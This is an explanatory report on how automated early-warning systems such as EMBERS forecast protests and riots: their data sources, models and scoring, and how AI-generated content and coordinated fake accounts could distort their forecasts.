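# Can automated early warning systems anticipate unrest driven by AI-generated content?

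## What do early warning systems for unrest predict, and where does AI-generated content come in?

An early warning system for unrest is software that regularly forecasts protests, strikes and riots for named places and dates, before news outlets report them. Governments, aid agencies and researchers have run such systems since the early 2010s. The systems use public data, including news articles, exchange rates, food prices, web searches and, in some cases, social media posts. Now that anyone can use AI to generate a convincing picture or video in minutes, some of those posts show events that never happened, and some come from accounts with no real person behind them. Whether such posts make a forecast less accurate depends first on what the system is predicting.

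Unrest here means protests, strikes, riots and similar collective action in public places, whether peaceful or violent, but not war or terrorism. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) includes strikes against private companies, because they can disrupt daily life and draw the government in, but excludes crime for private gain. Under its definition, gang members stopping buses to extort money from the owners is not unrest, but a later march against the government's failure to control the gangs is. The *CAST methodology*, the guide to a forecasting tool from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, classes a demonstration as a protest as long as the participants stay peaceful, even if someone attacks them, and as a riot once they throw rocks or destroy property.

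### What one forecast contains

Ramakrishnan's team ran a system called EMBERS across ten Latin American countries from November 2012. Each warning gave a predicted protest's date, city, participating group, reason and probability. The group came from a fixed list that included labour, education, medical workers and religious groups. The reason came from seven broad classes, such as housing or employment and wages, and the warning also forecast whether the protest would be violent. One warning forecast a violent protest over economic policy by people in the business sector in Caracas on 18 February 2014.

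*A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found considerable variation in key parameters among systems. A system's name is also a poor guide to its output. ACLED's Conflict Alert System, for instance, forecasts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians each province will see in a four-week period. It uses protests and riots as inputs but does not forecast them. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) uses news headlines to forecast roadblocks, a common form of protest in Bolivia. It gives one probability per day for the whole country, up to seven days ahead. It could not make forecasts for each road because more than 90% of the headlines do not name one.

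### Structural risk and particular crowds

Structural risk models estimate how prone a country is to unrest from conditions that mostly change slowly, such as income, type of government and past unrest. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Forecasting Social Unrest*, Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021) used a machine learning model with more than 340 indicators for 125 countries to estimate the probability of unrest in the following year. The model was right about two-thirds of the time, and earlier unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones were among the main drivers of its predictions. A finance ministry might use such a forecast for planning, but it can't be used to predict unrest on a particular day.

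Even the year of an uprising can be hard to predict. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) built models from four rival theories of why people rise up, combined the models' strongest variables, and forecast major nonviolent uprisings in 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed, which they took as a sign that people's choices matter more than structural conditions. In *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, Oswald (2026) argues that structural indicators help to show which countries are at risk but do little to show when unrest will happen.

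Event-level systems forecast that people will gather in a particular place on a particular day, or within a few days of it, so they need signals that change quickly, such as social media activity. When Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, removed the social media sources from EMBERS, the share of protests it anticipated fell by a third. Oswald takes a middle approach, forecasting monthly protests in 93 autocracies from edits to Wikipedia pages on contested subjects such as censorship and women's rights. This is faster than using national statistics, but the forecasts are much less specific than those for a particular city and day.

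How AI-generated content can affect a forecast depends on the model's inputs. Ten thousand fake accounts cannot change a province's infant mortality rate, which is one of the inputs to ACLED's model, but they can easily change the number of posts that contain the word "protest". Models without social media inputs are exposed mainly indirectly, when a false report is added to the list of past events used to train them.

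Event-level systems can also forecast planned unrest much more easily than spontaneous unrest, because organisers announce it in advance. Spontaneous unrest breaks out after a trigger, with no announced date, though the grievance behind it may have been plain for years. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025), a study of Indian news, starts from the hypothesis that a large mobilisation needs many people and therefore an announcement, which software can look for. Muthiah and colleagues likewise report that the largest protests they saw were mostly planned. They also describe recurring events, such as the weekly demonstrations in Argentina and Chile by mothers whose children disappeared under the dictatorships, and "black swans" that nobody could reasonably foresee.

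### How to score a warning

Scoring forecasts requires an event record, a list of the events that did happen. For EMBERS, analysts at MITRE, an independent evaluator, compiled it from newspapers without the forecasting team's involvement. *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (2021) sorts such records into human-coded and machine-coded ones. People with local knowledge can judge whether a report is credible, but the work is slow, and Muthiah and colleagues describe it as the most labour-intensive part of their project. Software that turns news articles into events is quicker but can record a false report as a real event. A protest that no newspaper covered is not counted in the scoring. The opposite error is a phantom event, a protest or riot that appears in posts or in the event record but did not take place.

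In a hypothetical example, a system covers ten cities for ten days, or 100 city-days. Protests take place on 4 of those city-days. The system issues 6 warnings, and 3 are right.

| | Protest | No protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No warning | 1 | 93 | 94 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a matching event, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. Recall is the share of events that were preceded by a matching warning, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The base rate is how often unrest occurs regardless of any signal, here 4% of city-days. When unrest is rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a system. This one was right on 96 of 100 city-days (3 with correct warnings and 93 with neither a warning nor unrest), but a system that never issued a warning would also have been right on 96.

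The base rate is also needed to judge precision. In the example, warnings sent out at random would be right about 4% of the time, so 50% is a large improvement. In the Bolivian study, about 38 to 41% of days had a roadblock somewhere on the main routes, so warning every day would give a precision of about 40% and a recall of 100%. The base rate depends largely on the unit of counting. Oswald reports that 62% of country-months in Africa saw at least one security incident (conflict rather than protest), against 18% of province-months. It also depends on the kind of event. In the autocracies that Oswald studied, anti-government protests occurred in 25 to 30% of observations and pro-government ones in 5 to 7%.

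Evaluators have to choose what counts as a match between a warning and an event. EMBERS's evaluation let a warning match an event in the same country if the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart; a stricter version also required the two places to be within 300 kilometres. A looser rule raises both precision and recall, so systems evaluated under different rules are hard to compare.

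Lead time is the number of days between the warning and the first news report of the event. If the system sends its warning on Monday, the crowd gathers on Thursday and newspapers report it on Friday, the lead time is four days. A warning sent on Thursday evening, when the crowd has already gathered, still has a lead time of one day. This measure is therefore more useful to an analyst who wants to know about events before they are reported than to someone who has to clear a road before the crowd arrives.

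A probability forecast gives users a number instead of a simple warning, such as a 30% chance of a protest in Caracas on Friday. Users decide how high the number must be before they act. A lower threshold catches more protests but brings more false alarms. Muthiah and colleagues found that some government analysts preferred this because they meant to do their own filtering, while others wanted fewer, more reliable warnings. The probabilities also need checking for calibration (about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen) and with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

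### Synthetic content and inauthentic amplification

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses a slightly wider definition that includes other algorithms but requires the alteration to be significant. Neither definition requires the content to be false or its maker to mean harm. In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) describes amateur sleuths who ran the FBI's blurry pictures of a shooting suspect through AI sharpening tools, presumably to help. The resulting images showed a man with a different facial structure and a different shirt. Real footage can also mislead. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, X's chatbot Grok misidentified an old video of a Sudanese airport as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

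Inauthentic amplification means using fake, automated or secretly coordinated accounts to make content of any kind look more popular than it is. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) notes that people who think about information operations often ask only whether the content is hateful, threatening or false. The company's current rules, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, apply regardless of content or ideology. They focus on deception by networks of accounts under common control, and earlier versions expressly banned misleading users about how popular something was.

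Synthetic content can spread without inauthentic amplification, as when a man believes an AI-generated video and sends it to his whole family. Fake accounts can also amplify genuine content, as when five hundred of them raise the ranking of a real video of a police beating. A tool that detects AI-made video would catch only the first case, and a tool that detects coordination would catch only the second. Synthetic content and inauthentic amplification can also occur together. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examines a botnet in which 1,140 coordinated accounts used ChatGPT to write posts for cryptocurrency scams and the like.

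Amplification can distort the results of a system that counts posts, even when no reader is fooled. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts active on Japanese-language X, of which X had suspended almost 97% by the time the researchers checked. Most of the accounts' posts drew no discussion from ordinary users, and the reactions they did get came mostly from inside the network. A keyword counter would still have recorded heavy activity.

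### Four roles for AI-generated content

AI-generated content can trigger unrest, add to existing anger, depict unrest that never happened, or circulate once unrest is under way. One clip may do more than one of these. For example, a fake video of a riot in one town may bring a real crowd onto the street in the next.

A trigger is a piece of content without which people would not have protested. Muthiah and colleagues name viral videos of police brutality among the things that can set off spontaneous protest, and a convincing fake could presumably do the same. Forecasters may have only hours to make a prediction. Finding the video is easier than predicting whether it will set off a protest, because many inflammatory videos circulate every day and most set off nothing.

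Perhaps more often, AI-generated content feeds anger that already exists. During the 2024 riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, AI-generated songs urged people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker, according to Stockwell. The anger would show up in the data even without the songs, so it is hard to tell what the songs added. A jump in hostile posts could mean that more people are angry or that the same few people are using AI to post more, and these call for different forecasts.

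Depictions of unrest that never happened produce false alarms. Less obviously, they can also corrupt the event record when a news site or an automatic coder picks up the story and the false event is recorded as real. The mistaken warning then counts as correct, measured precision rises, and the next version of the model learns from a protest that never took place. Similar content has already circulated in war. Stockwell notes that both sides in the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran spread AI-generated videos of missile strikes on cities.

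People also make content after a riot has started, such as mocking images and false reports of arrests. This content may prolong the riot, but it cannot have started it. Its volume rises and falls with the unrest, so a model trained on daily totals can easily treat it as an early sign. The usual definition of lead time makes this error harder to spot, because a warning based on posts made during a riot still counts as early if newspapers report the riot the next morning.

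## How does a system turn posts into a forecast?

EMBERS, the Latin American system, is the best documented of its kind. IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, funded it under a programme to forecast events from publicly available data. EMBERS handles each post in four stages. It collects the post (ingestion), identifies the dates and places the words refer to (enrichment), passes the post to five forecasting models (modelling) and decides which of the models' warnings to send (selection). The system ran without a person checking each warning and, according to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, issued more than 12,000 in its first 15 months.

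### Collecting posts and resolving dates and places

EMBERS collected tweets, blogs, news articles, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and statistics on the use of Tor, a network that hides people's identity and location online. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and the people who sent those had smartphones and tended to be better off. To find more tweets from Latin America, EMBERS also searched for place names in users' profiles and in the tweets themselves. This gave it many more tweets, but users can type any location into their profiles, and nobody checks it.

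During enrichment, software identifies the language of a text, splits it into words, reduces each word to its dictionary form ("planning" becomes "plan") and labels the names of people, places and organisations. It then turns relative dates into calendar dates, so "Friday" in a tweet sent on 10 June 2014 becomes 13 June. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the date software was right a little over 80% of the time.

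Places are harder, because a news article often mentions several. EMBERS used probabilistic soft logic, a method that combines many weighted rules, each of which can be partly true. One rule is that if an article contains a place name, and the name refers to a certain place, then the article is about that place. Suppose the software assigns a value of 1.0 (certain) to "Washington" being a place name and 0.6 to it referring to Washington DC. The method adds the two values and subtracts 1, which gives 0.6, so the article satisfies the rule if the value for "this article is about Washington DC" is at least 0.6. If that value is only 0.1, the article breaks the rule by 0.5. The software looks for the set of values that breaks the rules least overall, giving some rules more weight than others. For example, a place name on its own has twice the weight of one inside a title such as "mayor of Buenos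 Aires".

One Venezuelan article announced a student march in the capital on the following Sunday, but also described clashes in other districts and quoted a local mayor. The software gave Caracas a confidence of 0.42, the nearby municipalities of Baruta and Chacao 0.26 each, and a town in Cuba named Venezuela 0.05.

### How an announcement becomes a warning

The planned-protest model searches for announcements of protests. Muthiah and colleagues checked the background of 288 protests and found advance notice in the media for 225. Another 49 were spontaneous, and the evidence on the remaining 14 was unclear.

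The model searches for sentences that mention a future date and pair a word such as "protest", "march" or "strike" with a verb such as "plan", "announce" or "organise". The words can take any grammatical form, and a limited number of other words can come between them. With a limit of four, the phrase "plan protest" matches "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow". Experts supplied the first few phrases. Software then extracted more phrases with the same grammatical structure from sentences that contained a protest word and a future date, and an expert reviewed them. This produced 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. A tweet must also have at least 20 retweets. Facebook event pages took less work, because most already gave a date and a place.

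Suppose that on Tuesday 10 June 2014 a teachers' union in Rosario, Argentina, posts in Spanish, "Teachers are planning a march next Saturday at the square over unpaid wages." Once 20 people have retweeted it, the model turns it into a warning.

| Words in the post | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "planning a march" | Matches a phrase that pairs "plan" with "march" | A planned protest |
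| "next Saturday" | Counts forward from the date of the post | 14 June 2014 |
| "at the square" | Finds no city, so uses the union's profile | Rosario, Argentina |
| "Teachers" | Classifies the group | Education |
| "unpaid wages" | Classifies the reason | Employment and wages, non-violent |

EMBERS forecasts protests by city, so it does not have to identify which square the union means. It looks for the city first in coordinates, then in a place the user tagged, and finally in place names in the profile or the text. It identifies the group and the reason for the protest with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that learns from past examples how often each word appears in each category. "Wages" appears far more often in texts about employment protests than in texts about housing, so it makes the classifier more likely to choose employment. EMBERS then assigns the forecast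 a probability based partly on how reliable the model and the source have been.

The date is the easiest part to get wrong. Some people use "next Saturday" for 14 June and others for 21 June. If the system forecasts the 14th and the march takes place on the 21st, the warning still counts as a match because it is within the seven-day window, but it scores zero for date accuracy.

### The other four models

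Dynamic query expansion is useful when people protest about something new. It starts with a few words such as "protest" and "march", collects the tweets that contain them, and ranks the other words in those tweets by how characteristic they are. It then searches again with the top-ranked words, and the list usually stops changing after three to five rounds. The model looks for clusters of matching tweets in one area and decides whether to issue a warning. In their review of EMBERS's first four years, Muthiah and colleagues describe how it picked up Venezuelan protests in 2014 over a shortage of toilet paper, a term few people would have put on a list of protest keywords in advance.

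The volume-based model uses a fixed list and counts how often people use the words on it. It filters each country's tweets with 614 words, 192 phrases and the names of politicians and parties, and keeps only those with at least three matches. It combines the daily counts with counts from news and blogs, the exchange rate, Tor use and two databases of events that software has extracted from the news. The model is a logistic regression:

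log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of unrest in the country, each x is a signal, such as the number of tweets containing "strike" that day, and each b is a weight learned from past data. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 0.7 means each extra unit of that signal roughly doubles the odds of unrest. With many possible signals, some will match past protests by chance. The model therefore uses LASSO, a technique that penalises large weights and sets many to zero, leaving a shorter list of signals.

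Keyword counts include many irrelevant posts. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) reports that only about 30% of randomly sampled Chinese posts containing protest or strike keywords were about protests or strikes. To filter out some of these irrelevant posts, EMBERS required three keyword matches per tweet.

The cascade model tracks how a topic spreads from one Twitter user to another. If someone tweets about a topic and a follower tweets about it soon afterwards, the model assumes that the first person influenced the second and adds the new tweet to the cascade. It then checks the second person's followers, and so on, until nobody tweets about the topic soon enough. It also builds cascades from the network of people who mention or retweet each other. Each day the model measures the cascades' size, duration and number of participants, and estimates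 the probability of a protest on the same topic the next day. The assumption about influence can be wrong, because two people who follow each other may both be reacting to the same news.

The history-only baseline doesn't use posts. It searches the last three months of the event record for combinations of place, reason, group and weekday that occurred at least twice, and forecasts two weeks ahead that they will occur again. If teachers in Rosario have marched over wages on two recent Wednesdays, the model predicts another march on a Wednesday. About two-thirds of combinations occur only once in three months, so the baseline leaves them out. It is still useful because many protests are routine.

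### Choosing which warnings to send

The five models share some of their data, so they often predict the same protest. EMBERS discards exact duplicates. If two warnings differ only in date, by no more than two days, it treats them as one event and updates the earlier warning. It also uses the event record to fill in missing details. If a model predicts an unlikely combination, such as a farmers' protest in a city that has never had one, EMBERS can change the city to the nearby one where such protests have been most common. This corrects many location errors, but it could also move a correct warning about a city's first farmers' protest to the wrong place.

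Muthiah and colleagues tuned each model for high precision and relied on combining the models for high recall. This works only if the models find different protests. Suppose two models issue ten warnings each, and eight of each ten are right. If they find different protests, the combined list has 16 correct warnings out of 20, so precision is still 80% and the system finds twice as many protests as either model alone. If they find the same eight protests but raise different false alarms, the combined list has eight correct warnings out of 12. Precision falls to 67%, and the system finds no more protests than one model would.

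The last step is suppression, in which EMBERS uses a model trained on past warnings to predict the quality of each new one and drops those below a cut-off. Suppose that in a month with 80 protests the system has 100 candidate warnings, of which 60 are right. Precision is 60% and recall is 75%. If EMBERS drops the 30 warnings with the lowest predicted quality, and 8 of those were right, then 52 of the remaining 70 are right. Precision rises to 74% and recall falls to 65%. EMBERS also records the messages and steps behind each warning, so an analyst can look up the posts that led to it.

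### Why posts can come before protests

Protesting takes time and can be dangerous, and people who stay at home benefit from a successful protest as much as those who take part. Posts can help overcome this problem by spreading a grievance to people who had not heard of it, telling people where and when to meet, and showing them how many others are going.

Numbers matter because many people will protest only if others do. In a group of ten, the first person might go whatever happens, the second only if one other person does, the third only if two others do, and so on. If they can all see who is going, all ten will turn up, but if the second person cannot see that the first is going, only the first will. Two towns with almost the same level of anger can therefore have protests of very different sizes, and posts may show the difference when surveys and economic data do not.

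None of this proves that social media causes protest, because people in angry cities may both post more and protest more. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, got around this problem by studying VK, Russia's most popular social network. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mainly his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home then joined. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, for reasons that had nothing to do with politics. The researchers controlled for the number of students each city had sent several years earlier and later, to separate the effect of VK from that of a city's ties to the university.

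They then studied 625 cities during the protests against electoral fraud in December 2011. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. They also checked for a link between VK use in 2011 and protests from before VK existed, including labour protests in 1997–2002, and found none.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported, in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, that the coordinates of 58 cities were wrong, which distorted two control variables, the cities' distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the link between student numbers and VK use almost disappeared. The F-statistic, a measure of the link's strength that researchers usually want to be above 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. The three researchers attributed this to the two corrected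 distances being nearly identical across cities, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. When they used driving distances instead, the F-statistic rose to 14, and the estimates came to about 4.3 percentage points and 18%.

Their explanation is plausible, because the original result also returns if they include only one of the two distances. But the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 12 percentage points. A simple comparison of cities with more and fewer VK users, without the student data, gives only about 0.5 points. The study is therefore much better evidence that VK increased protest than of the size of the increase.

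The way VK increased protest affects what a forecasting system should measure. In a later summary, *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) conclude that VK helped people to coordinate and did not turn them against the government. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users, and political content on VK was on average neutral or favourable to the government. Before the elections, people in these cities were less likely to say that they were ready to protest. But activists created VK groups to share practical details in almost every city that had a protest, and protests were more likely and larger in cities with more people in these groups. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. A system that tracked protest groups on VK would have had a useful signal, while one that measured anger would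 probably have detected little.

Social media spreads protest in China even though censors delete most posts that help people organise. Qin and colleagues used 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a list of 1,172 protests between 2006 and 2013 compiled from Radio Free Asia, a US-based broadcaster. They measured how closely each pair of cities was connected by counting how often people in one retweeted people in the other on unrelated subjects. They compared how protests spread between cities before and after Weibo's launch in 2009. If two cities had similar problems, protests should have spread between them before Weibo too, so the researchers subtracted this earlier effect.

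The researchers estimate that, because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the probability of a protest in any of the other cities within two days by 17%. Relative to the average probability, this was an increase of 34% for protests, compared with 21% for strikes. Weibo also made large waves of protest more likely. By 2013, the largest wave would have reached cities with about 6% of China's population without Weibo and nearly 15% with it. Weibo may also have made protests easier for reporters to find, which could look like an increase in protest, but the researchers report that their results hold when they account for this.

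In January 2013, a worker in Guangzhou who was owed wages set off a bomb, killing one person and injuring seven, including himself. People in nine cities were the first to retweet posts about it, and three of those cities had protests within two days. The protests were about labour rules, a polluting factory and seized land, and the researchers found no direct evidence that anyone had coordinated them. This case suggests that a protest in one city can be a warning sign for connected cities, even when nobody has posted a call to gather and the next protest is about something else.

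In the Chinese data, posts containing protest keywords in the average city rose from 4.4 on an ordinary day to 62.6 on the day of a protest, and the rise began only the day before. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) had already found in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* that these posts help to predict protests, but a model that relies on this surge may give only about a day's notice, while announcements can give weeks.

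The Russian and Chinese studies measure the effect of people being connected to a social network, not the effect of any particular post, so they cannot show how many people a single viral video, real or fake, would bring onto the streets.

### Wikipedia edits, web searches and language models

More recent methods use signals other than social media posts. Oswald uses the number of edits to Wikipedia pages to forecast monthly protests in autocracies. People tend to edit a page when they disagree about its subject, so a burst of edits may show that an argument is growing. He chose 48 subjects for each country, from religion and languages to central banking. Most of these pages get no more than one edit in a typical month, but a country's censorship page once had 787, against an average of about one. In Iran, edits to the page on women's rights rose sharply around activists' hunger strikes,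 sentencings and deaths.

The forecasting model consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts months by a series of questions, such as whether the censorship page had more than 20 edits. Models that combined edits with past protests often did best. Oswald reasoned that both sides of an argument edit the pages, and found that edits could also predict pro-government rallies.

Oswald's work on Google and Wikipedia data forecasts armed conflict, not protest. It uses searches and page views in seven major languages to measure interest in a country. Interest in Ukraine rose before Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022. Google publishes only relative interest, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a forecaster cannot see how many people searched. Oswald warns that interest can rise for unrelated reasons, such as a football World Cup. Most of the languages are spoken in many countries, so the data often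 reflect the attention of outsiders more than the mood of people who might protest.

Other researchers have applied the idea behind the planned-protest model elsewhere. The 2025 study of Indian news, for instance, searches articles for mentions of future events and extracts the people, organisations and places connected with them. Like the EMBERS model, it uses organisers' announcements as its signal.

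General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also make forecasts. A user might ask whether more than 1,000 people will protest in Rosario by 14 June. The model writes several search queries, and the software around it retrieves recent articles. The model picks out the relevant ones and summarises them. It then estimates a probability based on how often such protests happen and the reasons for and against this one happening. Developers can repeat the process several times and average the answers. The forecast is based on published news and what the model learned in training.

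This approach doesn't need a list of phrases. If a union has given the mayor until Friday to pay its members, a language model can take that as a sign of a coming strike, even if nobody has mentioned one. But the model answers only the questions it is given. Covering 100 cities for each of the next seven days would take 700 questions, each with its own searches, whereas EMBERS goes through all incoming posts and finds the places and dates itself. The model also writes its probability as text rather than calculating it from the frequency of past cases, so users need to compare its forecasts with what happens before they rely on them.

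## How well have these systems predicted unrest?

EMBERS offers the strongest evidence because its developers could not choose which forecasts to count. The system emailed its warnings to IARPA and MITRE as it produced them, and the date of each email became the forecast date. IARPA set the scoring rules, and MITRE compiled the record of events. Muthiah and colleagues report the results after 12, 24 and 36 months. Most other results come from researchers who tested their own models on past data.

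### How the evaluation scored a warning

Each warning that matched a protest received a quality score between 0 and 4, with up to one point each for date, place, reason and group. For example, on 3 March 2013 EMBERS warned that people in education would hold a peaceful protest over pay in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, on 10 March. On 8 March people in education held a peaceful protest over housing in Matinhos, 84.5 kilometres away.

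| Part | Rule | Warning | Protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Minus 1/7 for each day of error | 10 March | 8 March | 0.71 |
| Place | Minus 1/300 for each kilometre of error | Curitiba | Matinhos | 0.72 |
| Reason | A third each for forecasting unrest at all, for the reason, and for whether it is violent | Pay, peaceful | Housing, peaceful | 0.66 |
| Group | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Education | Education | 1.00 |

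One EMBERS warning scored 3.09, almost exactly the system's average after 24 months, even though it gave the wrong city, day and reason for the unrest. Police using it to manage traffic would have gone to the wrong city two days late, but it would have been useful to an analyst who only wanted to know whether schools in that state faced disruption.

Evaluators then paired each month's warnings with its protests in the way that gave the highest total quality score. Each warning could be paired with only one protest, and vice versa. Unpaired warnings counted as false alarms, and unpaired protests counted as misses.

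This method gives high scores too easily where protests are common. Suppose a country has 100 protests spread evenly over a month, and a system issues 80 warnings, also spread evenly, for randomly chosen cities. Under the looser matching rule, which requires only the right country and a date within seven days, nearly all 80 warnings would match a protest. Precision would be close to 100% and recall close to 80%, and only the quality score would show that the cities were guesses.

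Ramakrishnan and colleagues published one month of EMBERS results for ten countries. In six of them, every protest had a matching warning, and in Paraguay every warning had a matching protest. Brazil had a recall of 100% and a precision of 45%, so EMBERS must have issued more than twice as many warnings as there were protests in that country. Precision and recall in this evaluation therefore depend heavily on whether the system issued about the right number of warnings at about the right time.

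### Targets and results

| | Month 12: target | Month 12: result | Month 24: target | Month 24: result | Month 36: target | Month 36: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Quality (0 to 4) | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability score (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

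EMBERS beat the targets for lead time and precision every year. It met the recall target twice and then missed it by one point. It never met the quality target, which Muthiah and colleagues describe as the hardest because raising the total score requires improving several parts at once. A warning that was four days off on the date but right about everything else would score 3.4.

Muthiah and colleagues were surprised that lead time was the easiest target to meet. Organisers announce some protests weeks ahead, which raises the average. The 9.76-day average therefore doesn't mean that users had nine days' notice of a riot.

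The probability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so 0.88 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.12. When nearly all warnings are right, though, a system can get a score this high by always giving a high probability. If EMBERS had given every warning the same probability, equal to its precision for that year, it would have scored about 0.76, 0.94 and 0.89. Its real scores were 0.72, 0.89 and 0.88. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows a system's precision in advance, but it suggests that the individual probabilities added little. They were still useful for sorting warnings, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that those with higher probabilities matched protests more often.

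A better test of a forecasting system is whether it beats a simple guess. The EMBERS team built a comparison model that issued warnings at the rate at which protests had occurred over the previous three months. EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 higher than this model's under the looser matching rule, and about 1.0 higher under the stricter rule, which also limited the distance between the predicted and actual locations. In 2013 EMBERS also issued almost twice as many warnings that were right in every detail. Its advantage came mainly from unusual months, such as June 2013, when it scored nearly 0.5 higher during the uprisings. In a calm month such as November 2013, the simple model did about as well.

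Similarly, none of the separate models inside EMBERS had a higher average quality score than the history-only baseline, which uses no posts and scored 3.0. The query-expansion model, which uses only tweets, scored 2.97, the volume-based model 2.88 and the planned-protest model 2.76. The cascade model also scored 3.0 but issued warnings in only two countries. The query-expansion model beat the baseline in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, where people discussed politics heavily on Twitter. What posts add to a forecast is therefore best judged in particular countries and unusual months, because routine protests are fairly predictable from the calendar.

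### What happened without social media

Muthiah and colleagues also removed groups of sources from EMBERS and measured what changed.

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media data, EMBERS found a third fewer protests, but its warnings were more precise, more detailed and earlier. Muthiah and colleagues explain that social media is full of everyday chatter, while traditional media often carry or report calls to protest. Without news and blogs, lead time fell by more than half. An earlier version of their paper labels the table's rows by the source kept rather than removed, which can make the results look reversed, but the figures are the same.

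The percentages are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the starting values. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so if it rose by 79% it must have started at 56% or less. That is well below the 87% and 94% in the main results, so the team probably ran the test on a version of EMBERS that filtered out fewer warnings. For example, if precision started at 50% and recall at 79%, removing social media would have raised precision to about 90% and lowered recall to about 53%.

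Without any social media data, EMBERS would have missed about a third of the protests it otherwise caught. This is the most useful result in the EMBERS papers for a system that has to cope with AI-generated posts, because ignoring social media is the safest option. Muthiah and colleagues do not say what kind of protests these were. Missing a third of the routine marches would be tolerable, but missing the sudden riots would defeat much of the purpose of the system.

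### Which kinds of unrest EMBERS could forecast

Muthiah and colleagues sort unrest by whether its cause and its timing are known in advance.

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | Black swans |

For spontaneous events, the known cause is the long-standing grievance, not the trigger. Recurring events include fighting after Friday prayers in some countries and the marches by the mothers of the disappeared in Argentina. The "cause unknown" label fits this group badly, since the reason for the Argentine marches is well known. Black swans include unrest after a leader's sudden death.

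EMBERS did best on planned events, but even there its performance depended on small pieces of software. In March 2015, around a million Brazilians demonstrated for the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the start of the protests but not the sudden rise in their number. The team had recently switched to a new program for recognising dates. It did not support Portuguese, so the developers had translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules were not enough. For example, the program found no date in a text from 1 February saying that demonstrators would return "em catorze dias" (in fourteen days). The planned-protest model needs a date, so it missed many announcements. After language experts added and corrected rules, the program correctly returned 15 February.

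A similar problem occurred in Mexico after police opened fire on students in September 2014 and 43 students went missing. Protesters chose 1 December, the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration, for a national day of protest, and publicised it with the hashtag #1Dmx. EMBERS could not recognise the hashtag as a date, though human readers would have. It forecast a nationwide protest for that day from other signals but failed to name the cities, so it missed the month's largest peak in protests.

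Spontaneous events were harder to predict. In June 2013, bus fares in Brazil went up from 3 reais to 3.20, and the protests that followed grew to involve millions of people. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2014 that EMBERS had tracked the rise in protests quite accurately, and Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that it had missed the beginning. Once the protests were under way, organisers announced the next ones on Twitter, on Facebook and in the press, and the planned-protest model produced about 68% of EMBERS's warnings in that period. EMBERS forecast that protests would increase about tenfold and spread to many cities. On 26 June it warned of a protest in Fortaleza, where about 5,000 people clashed with police near the football stadium the next day.

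EMBERS had a similar record in the first weeks after the attack on the Mexican students. It issued a few extra warnings straight after 26 September and forecast an increase in early October about three days ahead. It then underestimated the peak on 8 October and missed bursts of protest on 13 and 22 October, but predicted the one on 29 October. It did better in Venezuela in early 2014, when it picked up some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal after an attempted rape on a university campus. It also correctly forecast that students would be involved and that the protests would turn violent. When Colombian truckers went on strike in February 2015, EMBERS forecast the start correctly but predicted too many protests on 11 and 12 February.

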